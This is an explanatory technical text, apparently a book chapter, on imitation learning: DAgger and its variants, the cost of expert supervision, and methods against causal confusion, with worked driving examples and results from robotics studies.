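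Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to that step and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It then repeatedly finds the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the policy's own, and shifts the policy towards actions with high values under that function. It never observes the reward. They prove that the number of expert queries depends on the size of the class of value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy.

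They also prove that recordings alone cannot achieve this. They construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, one of which is always correct. Any learner restricted to demonstrations still needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states in these tasks, because the recordings do not show what would have been equally good in states the expert never visited.

In four small control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Each method received 10 expert runs or 10 rounds of expert labels, and the researchers repeated every test with 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units but deteriorated as the networks shrank, while OVI performed well even with 2 units per layer. DAgger declined even though it queries the expert on the learner's own states. For a learner this small, more labels are not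 enough if it still uses its limited capacity to copy every action.

In general, the number of queries OVI needs for its guarantee grows with T⁵ and with the inverse fourth power of the permitted shortfall, so halving the shortfall multiplies the queries by 16. The experiments used a simplified version that trains a single policy for all steps, which the proof does not cover. Viano and colleagues did not plant a misleading correlate in any of these tasks, so whether OVI also prevents causal confusion is untested.

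## Having the expert label the states the learner reaches

DAgger (dataset aggregation) trains a policy on the states it reaches by its own actions. The policy acts, an expert labels each state with the action the expert would take there, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. Nobody has to identify the false cue, because a policy that relies on one soon reaches states where the expert's label differs from the action the cue predicts, and those states then enter the training data.

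### The procedure

Ross and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2011. It runs as follows:

1. Record expert demonstrations and train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a mixing coefficient β between 0 and 1 for the round. At each step of a rollout, the expert's action controls the system with probability β, and the policy's action controls it otherwise.
3. Run this mixture and record every state it reaches.
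4. Ask the expert for its action in each of those states, whichever of the two was in control.
5. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation.

Step 4 distinguishes DAgger from recording more demonstrations. If the policy drives towards a pedestrian without braking, the dataset gains a frame with the brake light off and the label "brake". The expert's own drives contain very few such frames.

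The mixing coefficient usually starts at 1, so that the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. Its average over the rounds must tend to zero. The simplest schedule sets it to 0 from the second round on. Another sets it to pⁱ⁻¹ in round i, for some p below 1. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives safety as a reason for mixing, since the expert takes most of the actions while the policy is still unreliable. Ross and colleagues add that early policies make many mistakes that later ones do not, and so reach some states that are irrelevant later.

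"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" compared schedules for handing control from the expert to the learner in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The expert was a planning program. It chose every action in the first round, and its probability of choosing each action was then multiplied by p after every round. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled frames, and the score was the average distance Mario travelled per stage, out of roughly 4,250. The policy reached 3,030 with p = 0.5 and 2,980 when the learner chose every action after the first round. With p = 0.9, the expert still chose about 14% of the actions in the last round, and the policy improved much more slowly.

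The theoretical guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last, so the choice of final policy matters. The 2025 textbook returns the last one. Validation has to use each policy's own rollouts, scored by reward or by agreement with the expert, because held-out demonstrations would again favour a policy that relies on the brake light.

### The no-regret argument

The guarantee comes from treating training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a policy before it knows which states will count. Those states come from rollouts of that same policy. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average disagreement between a policy π and the expert on the states from round i. The learner's average regret is the gap between its own average loss and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

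(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

An algorithm is no-regret if this gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far picks the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. This strategy is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point).

Suppose that after 20 rounds the best single policy disagrees with the expert in 3% of all collected states, and the average regret is one percentage point. The 20 policies then disagree with the expert in an average of 4% of the states from their own rounds, so at least one does so in 4% or less. If β is 0, those are the states its own actions lead to, which is why the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the run. Mixing in the expert's actions adds a term that goes to zero as β does.

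The learner does not have to keep all the old data. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that any no-regret algorithm, including gradient descent, has the same guarantee when it learns from each new batch in turn. For large networks, this can take much less computation than retraining from scratch.

The theorem does not strictly cover most policies that engineers train today, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The guarantee is also only relative to the best single policy available. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) stresses this point and cites a proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger may fail to converge to a policy with a low loss.

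In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of a run, but in practice far fewer can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. A person served as the expert, and each round was one lap of about 1,000 frames. The policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. At five frames a second, 15 laps amount to about 50 minutes of labelled driving. Adding more expert laps did not improve the policy trained by ordinary behavioural cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes.

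### How a false cue loses its advantage

A longer version of the invented drive has 1,000 expert frames, in which a pedestrian appears ten times for ten frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each appearance and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is seen" makes 30 errors because the network's perception is noisy. If the policy can adopt only one of these rules, cloning selects the light rule because it makes fewer errors.

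When this policy drives, the light never comes on and the car never brakes. Suppose pedestrians appear as often as before. The light rule now disagrees with the expert in every frame that contains a pedestrian, or 10% of frames, while the pedestrian rule still errs in 3%. After m labelled frames, the errors on the combined data are

light rule: 20 + 0.10m
pedestrian rule: 30 + 0.03m.

The totals are equal at m = 10/0.07, so from about 143 labelled frames onwards, retraining selects the pedestrian rule.

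The light loses its predictive advantage because in a rollout it shows the learner's last action instead of the expert's, while the expert still chooses the labels by responding to the scene. The same is true of any other trace of past actions, such as a trail of positions or a pattern across a sequence of images.

Expert labels on the states the learner reaches are especially useful when several inputs carry the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. Withholding the command just made the policy rely on the measured velocity instead. In a rollout, both the command and the measured velocity reflect the learner's own flying, so expert labels should weaken the policy's reliance on either.

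The correction in the worked example also lasts. Once the policy brakes for pedestrians, the light comes on again and correlates with the right action. But the light now repeats the policy's perception errors one frame late, as well as lagging whenever a pedestrian appears or disappears. If those perception errors are independent from frame to frame, the light rule is wrong in about 5% of the new frames, compared with 3% for the pedestrian rule.

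The number of labels needed depends on how much data the engineer already has. With 10,000 expert frames in the same proportions, the light rule makes 100 fewer errors than the competing rule, and it takes about 1,429 labelled frames to offset that difference. Giving the new frames more weight in training would reduce the number.

Mixing has the opposite effect. With β at 0.5, the expert soon brakes for the pedestrian, the light comes on, and the policy keeps braking because of the light. The light rule is now wrong for about two frames at each end of a pedestrian's appearance, or 4% of all frames, while the pedestrian rule is wrong in 3%. The engineer therefore needs about 1,000 labelled frames to tell the rules apart, instead of 143.

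### Results on tasks with a misleading correlate

De Haan and colleagues ran DAgger on their valley-car and hopper tasks with the previous action included in the input. It eventually earned rewards comparable to those of a clone that never saw the previous action, after hundreds of queries on the valley car and, according to the main text, tens of thousands on the hopper, although the appendix mentions only "hundreds of samples". When they limited DAgger to the few queries that their own causal method used, it earned lower rewards than that method.

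Wen and colleagues tested DAgger with two different numbers of queries, using the six robot tasks, clones and experts from their copycat measurements. The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

| Task | Size of demonstration set | Clone | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 1,750 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 820 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
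| Reacher | 1,000 | −64 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Hopper | 20,000 | 293 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 20,000 | 592 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Humanoid | 200,000 | 565 | 688 (100,000 queries) | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |

With 1,000 queries, DAgger closed more than 80% of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert on four of the six tasks. On the walker, these 1,000 labels, equal in number to only 5% of the demonstration set, closed 86% of the gap, but the first 100 closed just 6%, which is less than the spread between training runs. On the hopper, most of the improvement came from the first 100 queries, and a large gap remained after 1,000. On the humanoid, half a million queries closed less than 6% of the gap.

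These rewards do not show how much of the improvement comes from the policy copying its previous action less. DAgger also teaches a policy to recover from ordinary mistakes, which would help even if no input revealed the previous action. Running DAgger on policies that receive a single observation would help separate the two effects, but Wen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The Mario experiment is similarly ambiguous. The policy's input included its last six actions, and the clone often stood against an obstacle without jumping. Copying those actions could produce this behaviour, but Ross and colleagues give the simpler explanation that the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's rollouts reached those positions, and the policy eventually learned to get unstuck.

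Their handwriting experiment shows how DAgger handles a partly useful cue. The policy read words one letter at a time. It identified 82% of letters correctly without using the previous letter, and 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter as an input. When DAgger trained it on its own predictions of the previous letter instead, accuracy rose to 85.5%. The previous letter is a useful cue, but it is less reliable when the policy has misread it, and DAgger's training data include those misreadings. Removing the previous letter from the input would have discarded the cue.

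Noise can push a policy off the expert's path even without a planted cue. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) simulated a two-armed robot that fits a part with four holes over four pegs, with about a millimetre of clearance. They added noise to the robot's observations and actions. From the lowest noise level to the highest, the normalised reward of a policy cloned from 200 demonstrations fell from 0.43 to −0.55, while DAgger's fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. However, two offline methods that predict several actions at a time scored at least 0.42 at every level, so having the expert label the learner's states was not the only way to handle this kind of disturbance.

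### Where the method fails

The most obvious difficulty is that reaching these states can be dangerous. In the worked example, the car does not brake in any of the 143 frames that cover its one or two encounters with a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a partly trained policy reaches. A simulator removes the danger but requires an expert that can label any state. Drolet and colleagues wrote a scripted controller for this purpose and warn that DAgger's results depend on the quality of such an expert.

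On a physical system, a supervisor can take over from the learner. In *Aero-VPA*, a planner labels every state the drone reaches and takes control when a safety check requires it. Taking over makes training safer but removes some of the evidence against the false cue. Suppose a safety driver brakes from the third frame of each pedestrian's appearance and returns control only after releasing the brake. The light rule is then wrong in four frames per pedestrian instead of ten. The engineer again needs about 1,000 labelled frames, which means ten dangerous but shorter encounters.

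Sharing control is also hard for people. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes a system oscillate, so experts struggle to give good corrections.

DAgger cannot stop a learner from relying on a cue that still predicts the expert's label in the states the learner reaches. The book-pulling robot described earlier relied on the background colour, which does not change when the robot pulls the wrong way. If the rollouts take place in the same scenes as the demonstrations, the colour will keep predicting the expert's label, and more rounds will add examples of the same correlation. The scenes therefore have to vary as well. *IndustryNav* (2025), which uses a route-planning algorithm to label a warehouse navigation policy's training data, similarly warns that a policy trained in only a few layouts may not transfer to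 unfamiliar ones.

The method also fails if the learner cannot represent the right rule. Suppose the network's perception is so poor that the pedestrian rule errs in 12% of frames instead of 3%. The light rule errs in 10% of its own rollout frames, so its advantage grows with every additional label. Retraining will keep selecting a policy that never brakes, however many queries the expert answers. This is consistent with Viano and colleagues' results, in which DAgger performed worse as the learner's network shrank. A larger network or a better camera would help more than further labels.

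Missing inputs can have the same effect, but they don't always. Sometimes the learner can infer from its own history what the expert knows, and *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) treats DAgger's performance as an upper bound for its own method in such tasks. The humanoid may be a harder case, because Wen and colleagues trained its expert on the full state but hid the velocities and external forces from the learner. Two successive positions are enough to estimate velocity, but they may not reveal the forces. The network may also have been too small, or half a million labels may have been too few. Repeating the test with a learner that sees the full state would show whether the missing inputs were responsible.

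## What expert supervision costs and how to ask for less

In the pedestrian example, DAgger needed 143 labelled frames to drop the brake-light rule. Labels from a planning program or an already trained network take no human time, which is why Wen and colleagues could make half a million queries on the simulated humanoid. A person giving one label per second would need about 139 hours to answer that many, and would get some wrong.

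### What to count

Studies measure expert effort in different units, and a method that looks cheap in one can be expensive in another.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One expert action for one state | Time spent watching between labels |
| Minute of attention | Time in which the person can do nothing else | How demanding the work is |
| Takeover | One stretch in which the person controls the system | How long it lasts |
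| Context switch | One interruption of the person's other work | The work done after the switch |
| Supervised rollout | One run that someone has to watch or reset | How much the learner gets from it |

The last unit matters most on physical robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that real attempts often require human effort for supervision and resets, as well as time, energy and equipment.

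Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine several units into one measure of the burden per run:

B = C × (L + I).

C is the expected number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes per takeover. L and I are both in time steps. With L = 5, ten takeovers of 20 actions take 250 steps, while two takeovers of 100 actions take 210, although both produce 200 labels. The formula does not include time spent watching a robot that turns out not to need help.

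### Labels from someone who is not in control

DAgger requires people to steer a system that may not respond to their inputs. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people need feedback from the system to control it well. When the policy makes every decision, the person gets no feedback. When control switches randomly between the person and the policy, the controls seem to lag, and people may overcorrect.

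*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes both difficulties in training a drone to avoid trees. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply it should turn, so the researchers overlaid the camera image with a line that moved with the joystick. The pilot also had to react to the drone's unexpected turns, so the labels came late.

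*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot study in which ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a group on a table. After 60 runs, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Policies trained with DAgger, for which people labelled the robot's own runs afterwards, succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers found these labels highly inconsistent.

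Random mistakes are less of a problem than this result might suggest. In a simulated grid world, the same researchers randomised labels with probability 0.3, and with enough data both methods still matched the expert. Late labels are worse because their errors are systematic. Suppose the person labelling the pedestrian example is two frames late whenever a pedestrian appears or leaves. The pedestrian rule then disagrees with the labels in 6.8% of frames instead of 3%, while the light rule still disagrees in 10%, so the learner needs about 309 labels instead of 143. With a delay of four frames, the pedestrian rule disagrees in 10.5% of frames, and the learner keeps the light rule however many labels it gets.

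### Letting the person decide when to take over

HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) avoids these problems by giving the person full control for as long as they want it. The policy acts until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the system back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from these takeovers enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions. Five further rounds added about 2,000 labels each, although HG-DAgger's last round added fewer because the policy rarely needed help. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the labels worse.

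Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. In the first 5,000 recorded samples, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

These comparisons count labels, but a person using HG-DAgger has to watch the whole time. In the pedestrian example, suppose the driver takes over in the third frame of each pedestrian's appearance and returns control after the first frame without the pedestrian. Each takeover adds nine labelled frames. The light rule is wrong in two of them, and the pedestrian rule is wrong in 0.27 on average, so six takeovers are enough to overcome the light rule's lead of ten errors. Six takeovers need only 54 labels instead of 143,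 but with one pedestrian every 100 frames, the driver has to watch about 600 frames. The method also depends on quick reactions, and Kelly and colleagues advise against it where a person cannot recognise danger in time.

### Getting corrections without more queries

A person can also show how to recover from mistakes without waiting for the policy to make them. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the person's commands during the demonstrations. The robot drifts off course, the person corrects it, and the training data record the command the person intended. DART has no rule for when to request help because it collects all the corrections during the demonstrations.

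The noise should resemble the mistakes the trained policy will make. After an initial set of demonstrations, DART trains a policy and measures how its actions differ from the person's. If the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is the average of ddᵀ, where d is the difference between the policy's action and the person's. DART then scales this matrix to match a guess at the final policy's total error.

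In the human experiment, four people taught a robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave ten ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Cloning from ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 49% of trials. DART succeeded in 79% with the noise scaled to three times the measured error and in 72% with six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher noise level may have been too much for the people. Each policy used 40 demonstrations, so DART's improvement did not require more demonstrations, but the noisy ones may have taken longer, and the paper does not report time or workload. Laskey and colleagues argue that DART is easier for people than DAgger, but the experiment did not include DAgger.

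This kind of noise should help keep the system from relying on the brake light. If the system reverses the driver's pedal command in 5% of frames, and the light shows what the car actually did, the light rule is wrong in about 6.8% of the new frames and the pedestrian rule in 3%. About 263 frames of noisy driving are therefore enough to favour the pedestrian rule. The driver is in control except during about 13 one-frame disturbances. The noise would not affect a false cue that does not depend on the robot's actions, such as the background colour in the book-pulling task.

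*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (September 2026) adds the noise after the expert has finished. It starts with recordings of expert takeovers like those in HG-DAgger, then estimates the policy's typical error from simulated runs and from the actions the policy predicts along the recordings. It shifts the recorded states by noise of that size and labels each shifted state with a short, smooth movement back to the expert's path. The extra labels require computation but no further expert queries.

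The researchers tested this on a simulated planar arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. A policy cloned from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of trials. HG-DAgger raised this to 85.3% after four rounds of takeovers, while the version with noise reached 86.2% after two. In a more realistic 3D task, the first round of takeovers did not improve on cloning (57.4% versus 58.0%), but adding noise raised success to 68.8%. Standard errors in the 3D task were four to six percentage points.

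A planning program acted as the expert in both tasks, so the savings are measured in rounds of takeovers, and the time a person would have spent is unknown. The method also discards takeovers shorter than the sequence of actions the policy predicts at once, so it would waste some of a person's brief corrections. In the 3D task, the shifted states kept the original camera images, so the policy could still learn to rely on a false cue in the image.

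### Letting the system request help

If the system can tell when it needs help, the person can do other work in the meantime. ThriftyDAgger hands over control when either of two measures is too high:

1. Novelty is how much five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data, disagree about the action.
2. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task (discounted for delay), which a separate network learns from the outcomes of earlier runs.

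The person chooses how often requests should occur, for example in 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets both thresholds so that about that share of past states exceeds each. The algorithm returns control only when the policy's action is close to the person's and the risk is below its usual level, which makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger by training a simulated robot to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that the policy's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger does the same but requires closer agreement before it returns control to the policy. All methods started from the same 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps.

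| Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but took more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. By the burden formula, it places less burden on the supervisor only if each switch counts as more than about 61 time steps. But HG-DAgger also required someone to watch all 10,000 steps, and if that time is included, ThriftyDAgger takes much less of people's time. The methods also collected different amounts of data, so comparing their success rates does not isolate the effect of the triggers.

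Hoque and colleagues also measured human time directly. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots under all four methods. They played a card-matching game between requests with the three methods that request help, and watched the robots continuously with HG-DAgger.

| Method | Takeovers | Seconds operating a robot | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 | 5.1 | – |
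| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger required about 40 seconds of operating time per completed task. HG-DAgger required about 155 seconds of attention per task, because participants had to watch throughout sessions that averaged 793 seconds. Displaying all three robots at once was slower, which accounts for part of the difference. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as less demanding and less frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions frustrating and felt it kept asking for help in similar situations.

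The study shows how well people could help the robots during a session, but not how good a policy trained on the resulting data would be. A fixed request rate can also be too low for a poor policy, and Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

### Labelling only where policies disagree

The system can also let a rollout finish and then select a few frames for labelling. In the pedestrian example, the useful frames are those where the two rules choose different actions. The light rule never brakes in a rollout. The pedestrian rule brakes in 97% of the frames with a pedestrian (9.7% of all frames) and brakes by mistake in 3% of the others (2.7% of all frames), so the rules disagree in 12.4% of frames.

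Where the two rules agree, a label doesn't help choose between them because both are right or both are wrong. They disagree in only about 18 of the 143 frames that DAgger needed. The light rule is wrong in about 14 of these and the pedestrian rule in about four, so the light rule makes ten more errors. Labelling those 18 frames would settle the choice as well as labelling all 143. A person could label them from saved images without reacting in real time, but the car still has to drive all 143 frames.

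*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) applies this idea when the candidate rules aren't known in advance. It passes each observed state through one network 10 or 25 times, randomly switching off some units each time. The expert labels only a fixed share of the states, chosen because their predicted actions vary most.

In a simulated car-racing task, labelling the 20% of states selected by the method let the policy complete a lap in all five training runs, compared with two of five when a random 20% were labelled. At 40%, random selection also worked every time, probably because neighbouring frames are so similar. The results at 10% are unclear because random selection has a 40% success rate in the table but 0% in the text. On the HalfCheetah task, using 10% of the labels gave about the same performance as full DAgger, although neither matched the expert. The method reduces the number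 of labels needed but not the number of rollouts, and Haridas and colleagues did not measure human time.

### When every policy relies on the same cue

Disagreement is useful only if the policies make different mistakes. If all five members of an ensemble learned to brake when the light is on, none of them will brake for a pedestrian in a rollout, so their disagreement will be zero in the frames where a label would help most.

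Training each ensemble member on a different resample of the data offers some protection, but less as the dataset grows. With the original 1,000 frames, each member has about a 7% chance of getting a sample that favours the pedestrian rule, so the chance that at least one of five does is about 30%. With 10,000 frames in the same proportions, that chance is practically zero. More demonstrations therefore make the members more likely to agree on the wrong rule. Switching off units in a single network may protect even less, because every variant comes from the same training run.

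The closest direct evidence comes from Haridas and colleagues, who occasionally saw confident but wrong predictions. They warn that the algorithm can then get stuck, repeating the same failure because it does not request the labels that would correct it. When they built a dataset from scratch over 50 rounds, 30 rounds ended in similar failures. They suggest this problem as a possible cause but did not test it.

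Other results show that disagreement can be a good warning. Kelly and colleagues classed starting positions in their driving task as unsafe when disagreement was high, and their policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre from those positions as from the safe ones. But none of the experiments in the papers on these five methods, including this one, had a known false cue. They tested how well the methods handle covariate shift, so it remains an open question whether disagreement would reveal a shared shortcut.

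ThriftyDAgger's risk measure may be less vulnerable because it learns from whether the task succeeded instead of from the expert's actions. After enough failed runs, it could learn that driving towards a pedestrian without braking is dangerous, even if all five policies agree on that action. This requires a reliable record of which runs succeeded, as well as some failures, so the method is better suited to simulators than to real roads.

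A less demanding precaution is to have the expert label some randomly chosen frames. If every policy follows the brake light, each random label from a rollout has a 10% chance of contradicting them all, so 20 labels have an 88% chance of exposing the error. Another option is to train the policies to use different features, so that they disagree about the pedestrian from the start.

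## Finding which features the expert responds to by intervention

To remedy causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues train a policy for every possible subset of the input features so that the policies disagree. Some, for example, receive the pedestrian as input but not the brake light. The researchers then use a few expert queries or scored rollouts to find the subset that the expert responds to. Demonstrations are enough to train the policies, but the search needs these queries or rollouts because demonstrations often do not reveal which features cause the expert's actions.

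### Why recordings can hide the causes

Causal discovery tries to recover a causal graph from recorded data. A widely used method, the PC algorithm, tests which variables are independent given the values of others, and keeps the graphs that fit the results. A nuisance variable correlates with the expert's action A only through the past Z (the previous observation and action). Once Z is known, the nuisance variable should therefore add no information about A, while a true cause should still add some.

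De Haan and colleagues applied this test to the MountainCar task, with the previous action added to the input. They estimated how many bits each feature carries about the expert's action, first on its own and then given the past.

| Feature | On its own | Given the past |
|---|---|---|
| Position (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Velocity (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

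Given the past, the features add almost no information, so the test would lead us to conclude that the expert responds to none of them. The nuisance has the highest value, but this can only be estimation error, because the previous action is part of the past and so its true value is zero. The true values for position and velocity are also zero, because the simulator calculates both exactly from the previous position, velocity and action.

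The test assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the graph. Kaddour and colleagues use the converse, the Markov condition, to read independences off a graph. Deterministic dynamics violate faithfulness. For example, the expert responds to the car's velocity, but the past determines that velocity, so the expert's action is independent of velocity given the past.

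Unpredictable events restore some of the evidence. In the invented drive with 100 frames, the pedestrian who appears in frame 41 cannot be predicted from frame 40. Given the past, the pedestrian provides about 0.14 bits of information about braking and the light provides none, so the test would give the right answer. However, de Haan and colleagues point out that realistic inputs very often include parts that the past fully determines. For example, a robot's input may include a fixed goal that is the same at every step. The goal influences the expert's actions, but the test would classify it as a nuisance.

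### What interventions can establish

An intervention on the features removes the arrows from the past, including the deterministic ones. De Haan and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the formal version of a result mentioned earlier, that predicting the expert's response to every such intervention requires the right graph. Let G* be the expert's true graph and Ĝ the learner's. If

p_G*(A | do(X)) = p_Ĝ(A | do(X)) for every X and A,

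and the models are faithful, then Ĝ = G*.

The proof uses the fact that, once the arrows from the past are gone, a feature is independent of the action exactly when it has no arrow to the action. Two models with the same p(A | do(X)) must have the same features independent of the action, so they have the same arrows from features to the action.

Both graphs must have the form described earlier, with every direct cause of the expert's action among the current features. The proposition also assumes faithfulness, so strictly it does not cover MountainCar. But the proof uses faithfulness only after the intervention, when the past no longer determines the features, so the argument should still work for MountainCar.

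The condition is demanding because it includes observations that never occur in practice. A policy with the wrong graph can still perform well if it makes mistakes only on those observations. The proposition also gives no method for finding the graph.

### One network for every set of causes

With n features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues write each one as a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones in which a one means that the feature influences the expert. Instead of training 2ⁿ networks, they train a single network f that takes the mask as an input:

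π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask, which sets hidden features to zero. During training, the mask is chosen uniformly at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible features. The network needs the mask as a separate input because a zero could otherwise mean either a hidden feature or a real value. In MountainCar, for example, zero also encodes one of the three actions.

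After training, choosing a mask selects a policy. In the driving example, the mask that shows the pedestrian and hides the light gives a policy like model B.

### Scoring masks with rollouts

If the learner gets a total reward at the end of each run, it can use that reward alone to find a good mask by trying some out. This search needs no expert.

MountainCar has three features and therefore eight masks. The code that de Haan and colleagues released can run all eight policies for 20 episodes each, or 160 episodes in total. The search in the same code uses 20 episodes by default. It gives each feature i a weight wᵢ, initially zero, and repeats these steps:

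1. Draw a random mask that shows feature i with probability σ(wᵢ/τ). The logistic function σ converts any number to a probability, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the search favours features with high weights.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Refit the weights by linear regression on all episodes so far, so that a constant plus the weights of the visible features approximates the total reward.

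At the end, the search keeps the features with positive weights.

The following rewards are invented for illustration. The car loses one point per step until it leaves the valley, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

| Visible features | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | −200 |
| Position | −200 |
| Velocity | −130 |
| Previous action | −200 |
| Position, velocity | −110 |
| Position, previous action | −200 |
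| Velocity, previous action | −170 |
| All three | −150 |

If the search has tried every mask equally often, a feature's weight is the average reward with it minus the average reward without it. That gives 10 for position, 60 for velocity and −20 for the previous action, so the search keeps position and velocity. With τ = 10, the value in the released code, the next mask would almost certainly include velocity, and would have a 73% chance of including position and a 12% chance of including the previous action.

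### From eight masks to a billion

Thirty features give 2³⁰ masks, or about 1.07 billion. At one episode per second, trying each once would take 34 years. With one weight per feature, the search has to estimate only 31 numbers, including the constant, and every episode provides evidence about all of them.

This assumes that each feature changes the reward by a fixed amount, whatever else is visible. The invented rewards don't fit that assumption, because including the previous action lowers the reward by 40 points when the velocity is visible but has no effect when the velocity is hidden. The average effect of including the previous action is still negative, so the search correctly excludes it.

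The search could go wrong if the previous action were helpful on its own. Suppose it adds 50 points when the velocity is hidden, because it gives some information about the direction of travel, but still subtracts 40 when the velocity is visible. Its average effect is then +5, so a search that tried all masks equally often would keep it. Step 1 partly corrects this, because velocity soon gets a high weight and most later masks therefore show it. The weight of the previous action becomes negative once the velocity has been hidden in fewer than about four in nine of all the episodes so far.

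De Haan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the search ends with a single mask, and that the features are always independent under a distribution concentrated on one mask. This shows that the method can represent the right answer, but not that the regression will reach it.

### Scoring masks with expert queries

Where there is no reward, the expert's labels can take its place:

1. Run policies with randomly chosen masks and record the states they reach.
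2. In each state, calculate how much the policies disagree. The score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between each policy's action probabilities and the average over all masks.
3. Ask the expert for its action in the states with the highest scores.
4. Search over masks as before, but score each one by how well its policy predicts the expert's labels.

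The expert is needed only in step 3, and step 4 can then compare any number of masks on the same labels. (The published pseudocode fits the weights to the prediction error itself, which would favour the worst masks, so the sign presumably has to be reversed.)

The invented drive has two features, the pedestrian and the light, and so four masks. If each policy has learned the frequencies in the recording, then in the frame where the pedestrian has just appeared and the light is still off, the policy given neither feature brakes with probability 0.2, and the one given only the light brakes with probability 0.0125. The two policies given the pedestrian always brake. The disagreement score is 0.79 bits, compared with 0.09 in a frame with no pedestrian and no light. The expert therefore labels the pedestrian frame first, and the answer "brake" is evidence against the two policies not given the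 pedestrian.

In an ordinary ensemble, every member can learn the brake-light rule. This method addresses that weakness because one of its four policies sees only the pedestrian and has to use that feature.

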